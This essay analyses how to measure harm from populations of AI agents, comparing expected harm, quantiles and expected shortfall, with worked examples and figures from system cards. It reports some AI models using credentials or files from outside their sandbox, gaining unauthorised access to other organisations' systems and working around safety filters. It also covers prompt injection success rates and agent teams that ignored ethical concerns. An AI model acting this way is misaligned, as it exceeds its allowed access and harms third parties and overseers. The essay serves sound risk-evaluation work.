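# Average-case and tail metrics for harm in populations of AI agents

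## The harm of an agent population as a distribution

An AI agent is a software system, usually a large language model with tools and some memory, that pursues a goal with little human supervision. It might edit code, answer customers or move money. An agent population is any number of such agents working over the same period, whether they are copies of one model serving unrelated customers or a team whose members pass work to each other. The total harm a population does in a day or a year depends partly on chance, so a full description of it is a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible total. Evaluators rarely have the space or the data for a full distribution, so they report a summary, usually the average but sometimes the harm done on a bad day. The choice of summary matters because two populations with the same average harm can differ enormously in their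 worst days.

Most safety tests score one agent at a time, so they don't measure harm across a population. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, call this the typical practice. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, add that the usual score is a mean rate of task success, in which a harmless formatting error counts as much as a deleted file. They propose twelve further metrics but leave safety out of their overall score because, they argue, averaging would hide rare catastrophes. Yet their separate safety score is still based on an average, since it is one minus the product of the chance of a violation and its mean severity. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and commits a violation of the highest severity the other 1% scores 0.99. Developers also reason in averages. One of the main claims in Anthropic's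 *Risk Report* (2026) is that the "expected harm" from known misalignment (known tendencies of a model to act against its developer's intentions) is low, although other claims in the report concern catastrophic harm.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the basic reason for treating populations separately. Developers build and test AI systems in isolation, but these systems will soon interact, and errors that are tolerable in one agent could compound across a network. This was largely a warning about the future. The Cooperative AI Foundation conceded in *New Report*, its February 2025 announcement of the work, that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. Researchers have since produced some of them in the laboratory.

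### The loss and its unit

Let L, the loss, be the total harm a population of agents causes in a stated period, measured in one unit, such as dollars, leaked records or wrongly dismissed alarms. The unit needs to be chosen carefully, because failures per answer, per task and per population per day are different quantities, and a system can do better than another on one measure and worse on a different one.

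Suppose agent X fails once in 10,000 answers and agent Y once in 5,000. X is twice as safe per answer, but it needs 50 answers to finish a task and Y needs only 10, so X fails in about 0.5% of tasks and Y in 0.2%. Now suppose customers prefer the quicker agent and bring Y 5,000 tasks a day and X only 1,000. The Y population then produces ten failures a day and the X population five, so X is safer by daily total. All of these figures are correct, but only the daily totals describe L.

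Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports tests of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios in which the agent operates a computer through its screen. It succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 (0.07%) and five against the earlier Claude Opus 5 (0.18%). Fable 5.1 did worse when counted by scenario, with at least one successful attack in two of the 14, compared with one for Opus 5. Anthropic attributes the difference in successful attempts to noise, and the difference in scenarios is no stronger, so this evidence doesn't justify choosing one model over the other.

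In a coding test with a stronger attacker, success rates were high enough that noise matters much less. Without extra filters, 57% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, three times the 19% against Claude Sonnet 5. All the successes against Fable 5.1 came through an older model, to which the product hands some requests. The number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once was nearly the same for both, at 38 of 40 with Fable 5.1 and 36 of 40 with Sonnet 5. The rate per attempt is the relevant metric for an operator whose attackers get a single try, but if attackers can keep trying, the share of scenarios with at least one success is more relevant.

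### Means, quantiles and heavy tails

Take two invented populations, A and B, with the loss in dollars per day.

| Loss on one day | Probability for A | Probability for B |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | 90% |
| $10,000 | 40% | 9% |
| $60,000 | 10% | 0% |
| $910,000 | 0% | 1% |

The mean of L, or expected harm, is the sum of the possible losses weighted by their probabilities. It is $10,000 a day for both A (0.4 × 10,000 + 0.1 × 60,000) and B (0.09 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 910,000). The quantile at level q is the smallest loss that L stays at or below with probability at least q. At q = 0.95, it is $60,000 for A and $10,000 for B, so B looks six times safer by this measure. B's quantile rises to $910,000 only at levels above 0.99.

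Which population is worse depends a good deal on who bears the loss. An operator who runs many unrelated populations for years, and who can absorb a $910,000 loss in one day, will lose about $10,000 per population per day either way and has no strong reason to prefer A. A firm that would go bankrupt after losing $500,000 does have a strong reason to prefer A. The period matters too. B has a $910,000 day only once in a hundred days, but if the days are independent, about 97% of years contain at least one. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) includes both concerns in its definitions. It defines risk through the probability of an event and the extent of its impact, which is close to using the mean, and reserves "systemic" for events with very large consequences, even improbable ones.

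B's losses have a known maximum, but often the largest possible loss is unknown, and what matters is how quickly large losses become rare. Suppose a population loses more than $100,000 on 10% of days. If the chance of exceeding a given loss falls tenfold with every further $100,000, the tail of the distribution is exponential, and a loss above $800,000 occurs on average once in 100 million days. If the chance instead falls fourfold each time the loss doubles, a loss above $800,000 occurs on average once in 640 days. This second distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that large losses become rare more slowly than exponentially. A month of data is too little to tell the two distributions apart reliably.

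Each observation of L requires a population run, meaning a complete, independent trial of the whole population. Running a thousand agents for one day therefore gives only one observation of that day's L, although it gives a thousand observations of individual agents. Testing one agent thoroughly and multiplying by a thousand can misestimate L in two ways, because it ignores both dependence between agents and interaction among them.

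### Dependence and interaction

Under dependence, each agent fails exactly as often as it does in a test on its own, but failures coincide. Take 1,000 agents that each fail on 1% of days. If they fail independently, the population averages ten failures a day, most days have between 4 and 16, and a day with 30 or more comes less than once in a million days. If they all share one model and fail only when a common fault strikes, 99 days in 100 have no failures and the remaining day has a thousand. The average is still ten. No test of a single agent, however long, can separate these cases, since the agent fails on 1% of its days in both. (Expected harm stays the same too, so long as the harms simply add up. If a thousand simultaneous failures do more damage than a thousand scattered ones, say because no working agent is left to take over, it rises.)

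Agents built on similar models share vulnerabilities to the same inputs, which Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call "monoculture collapse" in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. Correlated errors also make a second checker less useful. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that even an imperfect AI system can make a laboratory safer as an extra layer of review, and that this depends mostly on whether its errors are uncorrelated with those of the humans beside it. If two checkers each miss 10% of hazards, together they miss 1% when their misses are independent and 10% when they miss the same hazards.

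Interaction occurs when contact with other agents changes how often each one fails. This is harder to handle than dependence for anyone who starts from single-agent tests. Under dependence, those tests still give the expected number of failures but not the spread, whereas interaction can also make the estimated average wrong. Reid and colleagues list several causes of interaction, including errors that propagate from agent to agent and a conformity bias that leads agents to reinforce each other's mistakes. Dependence and interaction can occur together.

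In Magistrali and Shani's experiment, agents running on a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, acted as security monitors that either escalated an alert to a human or dismissed it. Two borderline alerts differed only in whether one minor metadata record was missing. An isolated agent's probabilities of dismissing them differed by only 0.043. In populations of 12, where agents met in random pairs and remembered their last five encounters, the gap grew to 0.28 and reversed direction. This result warrants caution because the prompt rewarded agents for matching their partners, the small isolated gap depended on which answer the prompt named first, and the population gap almost disappeared once agents could read each other's reasons. On alerts with clear evidence, populations settled close to the isolated agent's behavior.

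De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, did without the reward for agreement. In the runs they describe most closely, 50 copies of one model took turns at random. Each agent saw the current opinions of all the others and then picked one of two positions. Across nine models and a hundred pairs of opinions, a single type of curve fitted nearly all the behaviour. The probability that an agent picks the first position is

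P(m) = ½ [tanh(β(m + h)) + 1],

where m runs from −1 (everyone holds the second position) to 1 (everyone holds the first), β measures the pull of the majority, and h the model's own bias. With β large enough and h small enough, a population that starts on the side its members disfavour can stay there for a long time.

When populations of Google's Gemma 3 27B started from a moderate imbalance on a question about gender and biological sex, some runs ended near one extreme and some near the other. The mean of those runs describes a divided population, which was not the typical outcome. The same model did not show this effect on a question about renewable energy and fossil fuels, and neither did Llama 3.1 8B on the gender question. These results concern opinions rather than harms, and "misaligned" here only means contrary to the opinion the group settles on from a balanced start.

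In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same business tasks to a single agent and to an organisation of agents with different roles, all running on the same model. With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations were better at meeting business goals but less ethical. On consultancy tasks, their proposals scored 2.9 points lower for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7, and 2.3 points lower after the researchers removed every refusal. The transcripts suggest this happened because managers split the task into pieces that no longer mentioned the ethical constraint, and agents busy with their own pieces ignored colleagues that raised concerns, then dropped them from later emails. With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap nearly closed on the consultancy tasks and a hospital task but persisted in full on a news recommender. It was mostly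 absent for OpenAI's GPT models. A single agent's score may or may not carry over to a group, and running the group currently seems to be the only way to find out.

### Test scale and deployment scale

Even without any contact between agents, tests are far smaller than use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, against billions a day for deployed models. If query i has probability pᵢ of producing some bad behaviour, and the model answers each query once, the chance of at least one instance among n queries is

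1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

At one failure per million answers and a million answers a day, the expected number of failures is one a day, and the chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. A test of 1,000 answers would have only a 0.1% chance of including a failure. Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or misbehaving in similar ways in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single outputs of the model), which could still mean up to 100 cases per million.

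The figure of 63% assumes independent failures. Suppose instead that failures arrive only in batches of 1,000, because one faulty update makes many agents fail at once. The expected number is still 1 a day, but the chance of any failure on a given day falls to about 0.1%.

Deployments also differ from tests in how many agents take part and for how long. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which groups below a critical size decline, while larger groups of the same agents grow because collaboration makes them more capable of tasks such as copying themselves. Even if every group a laboratory tests declines, a larger group might therefore grow. It is unclear how common such thresholds are in practice. Magistrali and Shani fitted a response curve to populations of 12 and used it to predict how populations of 24 and 48 would respond to an attack, with no sign of a threshold.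 However, the behaviour they studied was dismissing alerts, which is much tamer than self-replication.

Duration did matter in their experiment. They counted a population as captured when at least 75% of its honest agents dismissed the alert for three rounds in a row. With six adversaries among the 12 agents and reasons visible, four runs of 20 rounds produced no captures, but runs of 60 rounds did. An evaluator who stopped at round 20 would have reported no captures.

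*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing the whole system rather than its components, by putting all the agents in a sandbox, in the configuration they will have in deployment, and letting them interact over many rounds. Developers' multi-agent testing is still limited. Anthropic describes its automated behavioural audit as having "relatively thin coverage of multi-agent scenarios". These tests also yield little data for the resources they use, because a sandbox of a thousand interacting agents that runs for a week is only one population run.

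## What expected harm reports and what it leaves out

The thousand agents in the earlier example, each failing on 1% of days, average ten failures a day with or without a common fault because of linearity of expectation, the rule that the mean of a sum equals the sum of the means. If Xᵢ is the loss that agent i causes in a day, then

E[L] = E[X₁] + E[X₂] + … + E[X_N],

and this holds for any pattern of dependence between the agents.

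To prove this for two agents, let p(x, y) be the probability that agent 1 causes a loss of x and agent 2 a loss of y on the same day. The mean of the total loss is the sum of (x + y)p(x, y) over all pairs, which splits into the sum of x·p(x, y) and the sum of y·p(x, y). Summing p(x, y) over every y gives the probability that agent 1 causes a loss of x, so the first sum is agent 1's mean loss. Likewise, the second sum is agent 2's mean loss. The mean of the total is therefore the sum of the two agents' means, whether or not their losses tend to coincide.

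If the agents interact, the means in the sum must be the ones they have inside the population, not in isolation.

### Two fleets with the same mean

Suppose every failure costs 1. Call the thousand agents a scattered fleet if they fail independently and a synchronised fleet if they all fail on the same days. The mean loss is 10 a day for both, but the spread is very different. The variance of L is the sum of the agents' own variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair of different agents. One agent's daily loss has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. In the scattered fleet all the covariances are zero, so the variance of L is 1,000 × 0.0099 = 9.9 and the standard deviation is about 3.1. In the synchronised fleet each of the 999,000 ordered pairs adds another 0.0099. That brings the variance to 9,900 and the standard deviation to about 99.5. (Real fleets presumably lie somewhere in between.)

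| | Scattered fleet | Synchronised fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Mean daily loss | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3.1 | 99.5 |
| Days with no loss | 1 in 23,000 | 99 in 100 |
| Chance that 100 days show no loss | practically zero | 37% |
| Days of fleet data that put the standard error of the mean at 1 | 10 | 9,900 |

Testing a single agent can't distinguish the fleets, but if the 1% failure rate is already known, observing the whole fleet for one day is nearly enough to do so. A fleet with scattered failures has a day without any only about once in 63 years, so one clean day is strong evidence that failures cluster.

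An evaluator who has only fleet data is in a worse position, because they must estimate expected harm from the failures they observe. Over 100 days the scattered fleet produces about a thousand failures, so the evaluator can estimate its mean quite precisely. The synchronised fleet has a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of producing no failures in that time, and the evaluator would then naturally estimate its expected harm as zero.

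### The case for the mean

The main argument for the mean comes from expected-utility theory. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone who ranks all gambles consistently, and whose ranking meets two further conditions, ranks them by the mean of some quantity, called utility. The first condition is that no outcome is so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. The second is that mixing the same third gamble into two others doesn't reverse the preference between them. Applied to harm, this means such a person ranks options by the mean of s(L) alone, for some severity scale s. Someone who thinks 1,000 failures at once are worse than 1,000 failures spread over a year can build that into s, and a separate penalty for variability would then count the same dislike twice.

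Such penalties can also produce absurd rankings. Suppose an evaluator scores each population by its mean loss plus two standard deviations, and prefers lower scores. A population with an equal chance of causing a loss of 1,000 or no loss has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 500, so it scores 1,500. A population certain to cause a loss of 1,000 scores only 1,000. The evaluator therefore prefers the second population, although its loss is never smaller than the first's and is 1,000 larger half the time.

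There is also a moral argument. A customer who depends on one agent faces a 1% chance of a failure each day in either fleet. If the harms fall on different people and simply add up, nobody is safer in the scattered fleet, so it's hard to say who would benefit from switching to it.

A practical advantage of the mean is that it adds across agents, so it can be estimated by testing one agent. About 9,900 independent trials of one agent estimate a 1% failure rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value, and multiplying the estimate by 1,000 gives the fleet's mean. Observing the whole synchronised fleet would take 9,900 fleet-days, or 9.9 million agent-days, to reach the same precision. Testing one agent is enough only if the trials sample the conditions that trigger the shared fault. For example, ten thousand trials run on one afternoon would miss a fault introduced by an update the next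 month.

Even work on rare disasters often uses a mean. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a document from the Alignment Research Center, warns that training for average performance can fail to control the probability of rare, very harmful events. It proposes estimating the probability that a model's output triggers a catastrophe detector. That probability is itself the mean of a variable that equals 1 when the detector is triggered and 0 otherwise. The objection is therefore about which quantity is averaged and how well samples can estimate that average, and a defender of expected harm can accept both points.

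### Losses that grow faster than failures

The theoretical and practical arguments for expected harm justify different calculations. Expected-utility theory justifies taking the mean of s(L), where s measures how bad the total harm L is. Linearity of expectation justifies adding up the agents' separate mean harms. The two calculations give the same result only if s is linear, so that a thousand failures are exactly a thousand times as bad as one.

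Suppose a team of reviewers can repair 50 failures a day. Each repaired failure causes 1 unit of harm, and each unrepaired one causes 20. The scattered fleet almost never has more than 50 failures in a day, so its expected harm stays at 10 units a day. The synchronised fleet has a bad day 1% of the time, which causes 50 + 950 × 20 = 19,050 units of harm, so its expected harm rises to about 190 a day, 19 times that of the scattered fleet. The mean now distinguishes the two fleets, but nobody could have calculated it from tests of one agent, because it depends on how many agents fail together.

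Multiplying the failure rate by the average harm per failure and the number of agents gives a reliable estimate of expected harm when harms add up, but can be badly wrong otherwise. There is clear reason to doubt the estimate when a deployment's safety depends on a limited resource, such as human reviewers or backup agents. It is probably fine when each failure is a small, separate nuisance to a different customer.

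### Ruin and irreversible loss

Some losses prevent any later recovery. Suppose an operator has reserves of 500 and, with either fleet, earns 12 a day before losses and an average of 2 a day after them. With the scattered fleet, it will almost certainly never go bankrupt. With the synchronised fleet, a bad day in the first 41 days would bankrupt it, and the chance of at least one is 34%. The average profit of 2 a day applies only while the operator is still in business.

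A defender of the mean can reply that a day is too short a period. If bankruptcy ends the income, expected total profit is 2 times the expected number of days in business. Over ten years, the synchronised fleet's expected profit is then at least a third lower than the scattered fleet's, counting the debts that a bankrupt operator leaves unpaid. The mean reflects ruin if L covers a long enough period and includes what the ruined party can no longer do.

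This reply is harder to accept when everything is at stake. A gamble with an even chance of tripling everything of value and an even chance of destroying it raises the mean by half each round. After ten rounds the mean is about 58 times the starting value, but the chance that anything is left is 1 in 1,024. If value grows without limit, maximising the mean requires playing forever, which most people take as a reason to distrust it. The usual defence is that the value scale should flatten out, so that tripling an already enormous good adds less than destroying it takes away, and a maximiser of the mean would then stop playing.

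That seems right as far as it goes, but a defender who can always adjust the scale pays a price for it. "Minimise expected harm" gives no definite advice about catastrophes until someone writes the scale down, and people who agree on every probability may still disagree about the scale. The most extreme scale doesn't help either. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* defines a behaviour as catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world. If "never" means an infinite price, every system with any chance of catastrophe has infinite expected harm, and a one-in-ten risk ranks level with one in a billion. (This is the case that von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition about tiny chances rules out.)

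In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic bases only part of its argument on expected (mean) harm. It claims that expected harm is low from both known misalignment and unknown severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It argues separately that catastrophic harm is likely to be mitigated, with one claim for most reversible threats from internal use and another for irreversible ones. Keeping reversible and irreversible threats apart is a sensible precaution because there is no agreed scale for measuring both.

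### Infinite means and misleading samples

Expected harm can be infinite if the tail is heavy enough. Suppose every loss is at least $1 and the chance that a loss exceeds $x is 1/x. Half of the losses then lie between $1 and $2 and contribute at least 50 cents to the mean. A quarter lie between $2 and $4 and also contribute at least 50 cents, as does every further doubling, so the total has no limit. The tail index ξ is 1 in this example, and the mean is infinite whenever ξ is 1 or more. Two populations with infinite means have the same expected harm, even if one causes twice the damage of the other at every level of probability.

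The loss that a population of agents can cause is finite, since there is only so much money to lose and only so many records to leak. Capping losses makes the mean finite too, and in this example raising the cap from a million dollars to a trillion only raises the mean from about $15 to about $29. The cap matters much more for heavier tails. If the chance of exceeding $x falls only as 1/√x (a tail index of 2), the same change raises the mean from about $2,000 to about $2 million, so the reported mean mostly reflects the evaluator's guess about the worst possible case.

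A finite mean can also be hard to estimate. No 50-day test of the synchronised fleet can give the right value. There is a 61% chance that the test includes no losses, which makes the sample mean zero. Otherwise, it includes at least one bad day, and the sample mean is at least 20, twice the true value.

When harm is heavy-tailed, this problem persists even in large samples. If the tail index ξ is between ½ and 1, the mean of a large sample falls below the true mean with a probability close to ξ. At ξ = 0.9, about nine evaluators in ten would underestimate expected harm, and the tenth would overestimate it because their sample happened to include an enormous loss. Collecting ten times as many observations shrinks the typical error by a factor of about 3.2 when the variance is finite, but by only about 1.26 when ξ is 0.9.

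When large losses are scarce, the sample mean can be far from the true expected harm. This is a fault of the estimate rather than of expected harm as a measure. The sample mean is still unbiased, so the errors of many evaluators would average out to zero, but a developer with one test and one release decision can't rely on that. The same scarcity affects other measures. An average over the worst 1% of days depends even more heavily on large losses than the overall mean does. The mean doesn't always need the least data, though. When tails are heavy, a moderate quantile such as the median is easier to estimate because it doesn't depend on how large the largest losses are.

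### Rates without severities in system cards

Expected harm is the frequency of failures multiplied by their average severity. System cards, which developers publish about a model's testing, contain many frequencies and far fewer severities. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers one such frequency from Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. The behaviour is much less frequent than in Mythos 5, but whether expected harm fell as much depends on how severe the eliminated cases were.

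Suppose, using invented numbers, that in 1,000 scenarios an older model reads a harmless outside file 380 times and uses a stolen credential 10 times. If each file read counts as 1 unit of harm and each credential use as 1,000, the total harm is 10,380. A newer model reads a file 21 times and still uses a credential 10 times, for a total of 10,021. The rate of these actions has dropped from 39% to 3.1%, but the total harm has dropped by about 3%. Nothing suggests that this happened with Mythos 5.2, but a single rate that covers both files and credentials isn't enough to rule it out.

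Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 includes a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Its 37 scenarios involve irreversible harmful actions, such as stealing private data, destroying data and making unintended payments. An attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. The fifteen-attempt rate was 4.1% for computer use, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tools. To estimate expected harm, an operator would also need the rate for each type of damage, because the harm from a leaked customer database and the harm from a mistaken payment may differ by orders of magnitude.

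Some of the reported rates are shares above a cut-off. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines one from the Mythos 5.2 card. A judge scored transcripts from 1 to 10 for whether the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. The card reports the share that scored 6 or higher, which was 43% for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. This share counts a 6 the same as a 10. The post's larger complaint is that the card gives little information about the direction or size of the effect this awareness has on the model's behaviour. Awareness of being tested isn't a harm in itself, but a harm rate reported this way would also leave out how severe the harm was.

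The cards include some information about severity. For the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic checked by hand the attacks that succeeded in its browser tests and found that all of them were in low-severity scenarios, which makes the 2.64% success rate against Fable 5.1 without safeguards less worrying than it looks. The company also rated as low severity an incident in which Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in an outside tester's sandbox to read files, and it grades jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards) by severity. The Opus 5.5 card separates some results by topic. In long conversations, the model handled biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but it handled surveillance and influence operations worse. These details are more useful than an overall score, though to say whether expected harm rose or fell, someone would still have to decide how much weight to give harm in each topic.

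Developers have a reasonable excuse for not weighting harms by severity. The consequences in a test are usually simulated, so there is no actual damage to measure, and any weights would be the developer's judgement about its own product. If developers reported a separate count for each type of harm, readers could apply their own weights.

When real damage occurs, its frequency can be almost meaningless. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in tests built by one partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet although they were told they had no access to it. An early search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases, or one in 47,000. A later search of about 481 million, including many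 from other kinds of work, found all four and no others as severe, or one in 120 million. The rate fell by a factor of more than 2,500 because the later search covered far more transcripts, but the harm to the affected organisations was the same.

After disclosing the first three incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures. It published no formula for deriving the rating from the incidents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes such judgements as "a function of vibes", made after the company has gathered a lot of data, but adds that most of the resulting decisions are good. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk of Mythos 5.2 is "low".

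## Quantiles and averages of the worst outcomes

The mean can't distinguish the scattered fleet, whose thousand agents fail independently, from the synchronised fleet, whose agents all fail on the same 1% of days. Banks and insurers face the same difficulty with loans and policies, and they deal with it by measuring the bad end of the distribution directly. One common measure is a quantile of L, known in finance as value at risk:

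VaR_q(L) = the smallest x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ q.

The main alternative is expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst 1 − q share of outcomes. It equals the average of the quantiles at all levels above q:

ES_q(L) = 1/(1 − q) × ∫_q^1 VaR_u(L) du.

| Daily loss | Scattered fleet | Synchronised fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 10 |
| 95% quantile | 15 | 0 |
| 99% quantile | 18 | 0 |
| 99.9% quantile | 21 | 1,000 |
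| Expected shortfall at 95% | 17.0 | 200 |
| Expected shortfall at 99% | 19.3 | 1,000 |
| Expected shortfall at 99.9% | 22.1 | 1,000 |

The synchronised fleet's 99% quantile is 0 because exactly 99% of its days have no failures. An evaluator who looked only at this quantile would prefer the synchronised fleet to the scattered fleet, whose 99% quantile is 18. Expected shortfall at the same level reverses the ranking, because it is about 50 times higher for the synchronised fleet. The quantile is also unstable here. If the common fault struck on 1.01% of days rather than 1%, the synchronised fleet's 99% quantile would jump from 0 to 1,000. If it struck on 0.9% of days, expected shortfall would fall only from 1,000 to 900.

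Expected shortfall is easy to miscalculate when losses take only a few values, as Acerbi and Tasche (2001) explain in *Expected Shortfall*. Take population B from the earlier example, which loses nothing on 90% of days, $10,000 on 9% and $910,000 on 1%. Its 95% quantile is $10,000. Averaging all losses of at least that size gives $100,000, but those losses cover the worst 10% of days, not the worst 5%. The worst 5% consists of the $910,000 days and just under half of the $10,000 days, and its average is $190,000. Population A, which loses $60,000 on its worst 10% of days, has an expected shortfall of $60,000. B therefore looks three times worse than A, although its 95% quantile is six times smaller. (Papers on AI usually call expected shortfall "conditional value at risk", or CVaR, a name that some finance papers use for the simpler average.)

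Acerbi and Tasche seem too harsh when they decline to call value at risk a risk measure at all and compare using it to measuring temperature with a barometer. An operator deciding how many reviewers to have on duty can use a quantile to estimate the most failures to expect on all but the worst days. Quantiles also stay finite when the tail is so heavy that the mean is infinite, whereas expected shortfall becomes infinite too. But a quantile doesn't measure how bad the worst days are, since it contains no information about losses beyond its own level.

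### Adding up the parts of a population

The more technical objection to quantiles concerns what happens when someone combines several populations. Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath set out four conditions in *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999), and a measure that meets all of them is called coherent. In terms of losses, the conditions are:

- If one population never loses less than another, its risk is at least as high.
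- Multiplying every loss by a positive number multiplies the risk by the same number.
- Adding a certain loss of $100 raises the risk by $100.
- The risk of two populations together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

Value at risk violates the last condition, called subadditivity. Suppose two independent services each lose 100 with probability 4% and nothing otherwise. Each avoids a loss 96% of the time, so its 95% quantile is 0. The chance that both avoid a loss is 0.96² = 92.16%, so the 95% quantile of their total loss is 100. A company that requires each team to keep its 95% quantile at 0 would approve both services despite a company-wide quantile of 100. With 20 such services, each team's quantile would still be 0, but the company's would be 200.

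Expected shortfall at 95% is 80 for each service, since a loss of 100 fills four-fifths of the worst 5% of outcomes. For the two together, both fail 0.16% of the time and exactly one fails 7.68% of the time. The worst 5% therefore contains all the losses of 200 and enough losses of 100 to make up the rest:

(0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100) / 0.05 = 103.2.

This is well below the sum of 160. If the services shared a fault and always failed together, the total would be exactly 160.

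Acerbi and Tasche give a short proof that the expected shortfall of a combined loss never exceeds the sum of the separate expected shortfalls. Suppose two services run for many days. Their average combined loss on the worst 5% of days for that combined loss is the first service's average loss on those days plus the second's. Neither service's average on those days can exceed its average on its own worst 5% of days, so the combined average can't exceed the sum of those two separate averages.

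Subadditivity lets evaluators use tests of a single agent to compute an upper bound on a fleet's expected shortfall. Each agent in either fleet fails on 1% of days and causes 1 unit of harm each time, so its expected shortfall at 99% is 1. A fleet of 1,000 therefore can't have an expected shortfall above 1,000, however the failures coincide. The synchronised fleet reaches this bound, but the scattered fleet's expected shortfall is 19.3, so the bound can be very loose. It holds only when the agents behave in the population as they do alone and total harm is the sum of their individual harms. If reviewers can repair only 50 failures a day and every further failure does extra damage, the fleet's expected shortfall can exceed the bound.

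### Weighting the worst cases

Expected shortfall gives equal weight to everything in the worst 1 − q share and ignores the rest. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, generalised it to a family of weighted averages called spectral risk measures. For losses, they have the form

M_φ(L) = ∫_0^1 φ(u) VaR_u(L) du,

where φ(u) is the weight on the quantile at level u. Acerbi proved that such a measure is coherent exactly when the weights are never negative, add up to 1 over the whole range, and never decrease as losses get worse. The mean has φ(u) = 1 everywhere. Expected shortfall has a weight of 0 below q and 1/(1 − q) above it. Value at risk puts all of its weight at q and none on anything worse, which is why it fails.

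The choice of weights matters even among coherent measures. In the previous section, one population lost either 1,000 or nothing, with equal probability, and another always lost 1,000. Adding two standard deviations to the mean wrongly favoured the population that always loses. Expected shortfall at 95% scores both at 1,000 because it averages only the worst 5% of outcomes, which are losses of 1,000 in both populations. A spectral measure that is half mean and half expected shortfall ranks them correctly, at 750 and 1,000. With expected shortfall at 99%, the same blend gives about 15 for the scattered fleet and 505 for the synchronised one.

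Acerbi says that no purely financial argument determines the best weights, and he treats them as an expression of an investor's attitude to risk. Defenders of expected harm have a similar freedom in choosing the severity scale s. But s weights a loss by its size, whereas φ weights it by its rank among the losses that could have occurred, so the weight φ gives a $10,000 loss depends on what else might have happened.

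### Checking forecasts against actual losses

Suppose two teams forecast a population's risk each day and the operator later observes the actual losses. To compare forecasts of the mean, the operator usually squares each day's error and prefers the team with the lower average. This works because, over many days, the true mean has a lower average squared error than any other forecast. Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if some score favors its true value in this way, as Fissler and Ziegel (2015) explain in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*.

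Quantiles are elicitable too. For the 99% quantile, a suitable score gives a penalty of 0.99 for each unit by which the loss exceeds the forecast and 0.01 for each unit by which it falls short. Tilmann Gneiting showed in 2011 that expected shortfall on its own isn't elicitable. For example, population C loses 10 every day, and population D loses 100 on 0.5% of days and nothing otherwise. Both have an expected shortfall of 10 at the 95% level, so a suitable score would make 10 the best forecast for each. It would also make 10 the best forecast for an operator who tosses a coin each day to decide which one to run, because the operator's expected score is the average of the expected scores for C and D. But the worst 5% of the operator's days contain D's losses of 100 (0.25% of days) and some of C's losses of 10 (4.75%), so the operator's expected shortfall is 14.5 and no suitable score exists.

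This example also counts against using expected shortfall to guide decisions. An evaluator who ranks populations by it is indifferent between C and D but considers a coin toss between them worse than either. This violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition on mixing gambles, so anyone who finds that condition compelling has a reason to prefer the mean of s(L).

The forecasting problem has a fairly simple solution. Fissler and Ziegel proved that value at risk and expected shortfall are elicitable as a pair under mild conditions, and so are some other spectral measures when paired with the right quantiles. For a forecast v of the quantile and a positive forecast e of expected shortfall, one score that works is

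log e + (1/e) × [v + max(L − v, 0)/(1 − q)].

For any given v, the average score is lowest when e equals the average of the expression in square brackets. That average is lowest when v is the true quantile, where it equals the true expected shortfall. So a developer that wants its forecasts to be comparable should publish both the quantile and the expected shortfall. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017), a thesis, also notes that joint elicitability only allows comparison of joint estimates.

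The thesis also covers expectiles, which are both coherent and elicitable on their own. The expectile at level 0.99 is the value x at which 0.99 times the average excess of losses above x equals 0.01 times the average shortfall below x. It is about 16 for the scattered fleet and 500 for the synchronised one, so it distinguishes them clearly. But it is much harder to explain to a board or a regulator than "the average of the worst 1% of days", and the thesis concludes that expected shortfall and other spectral measures have the most satisfactory properties overall.

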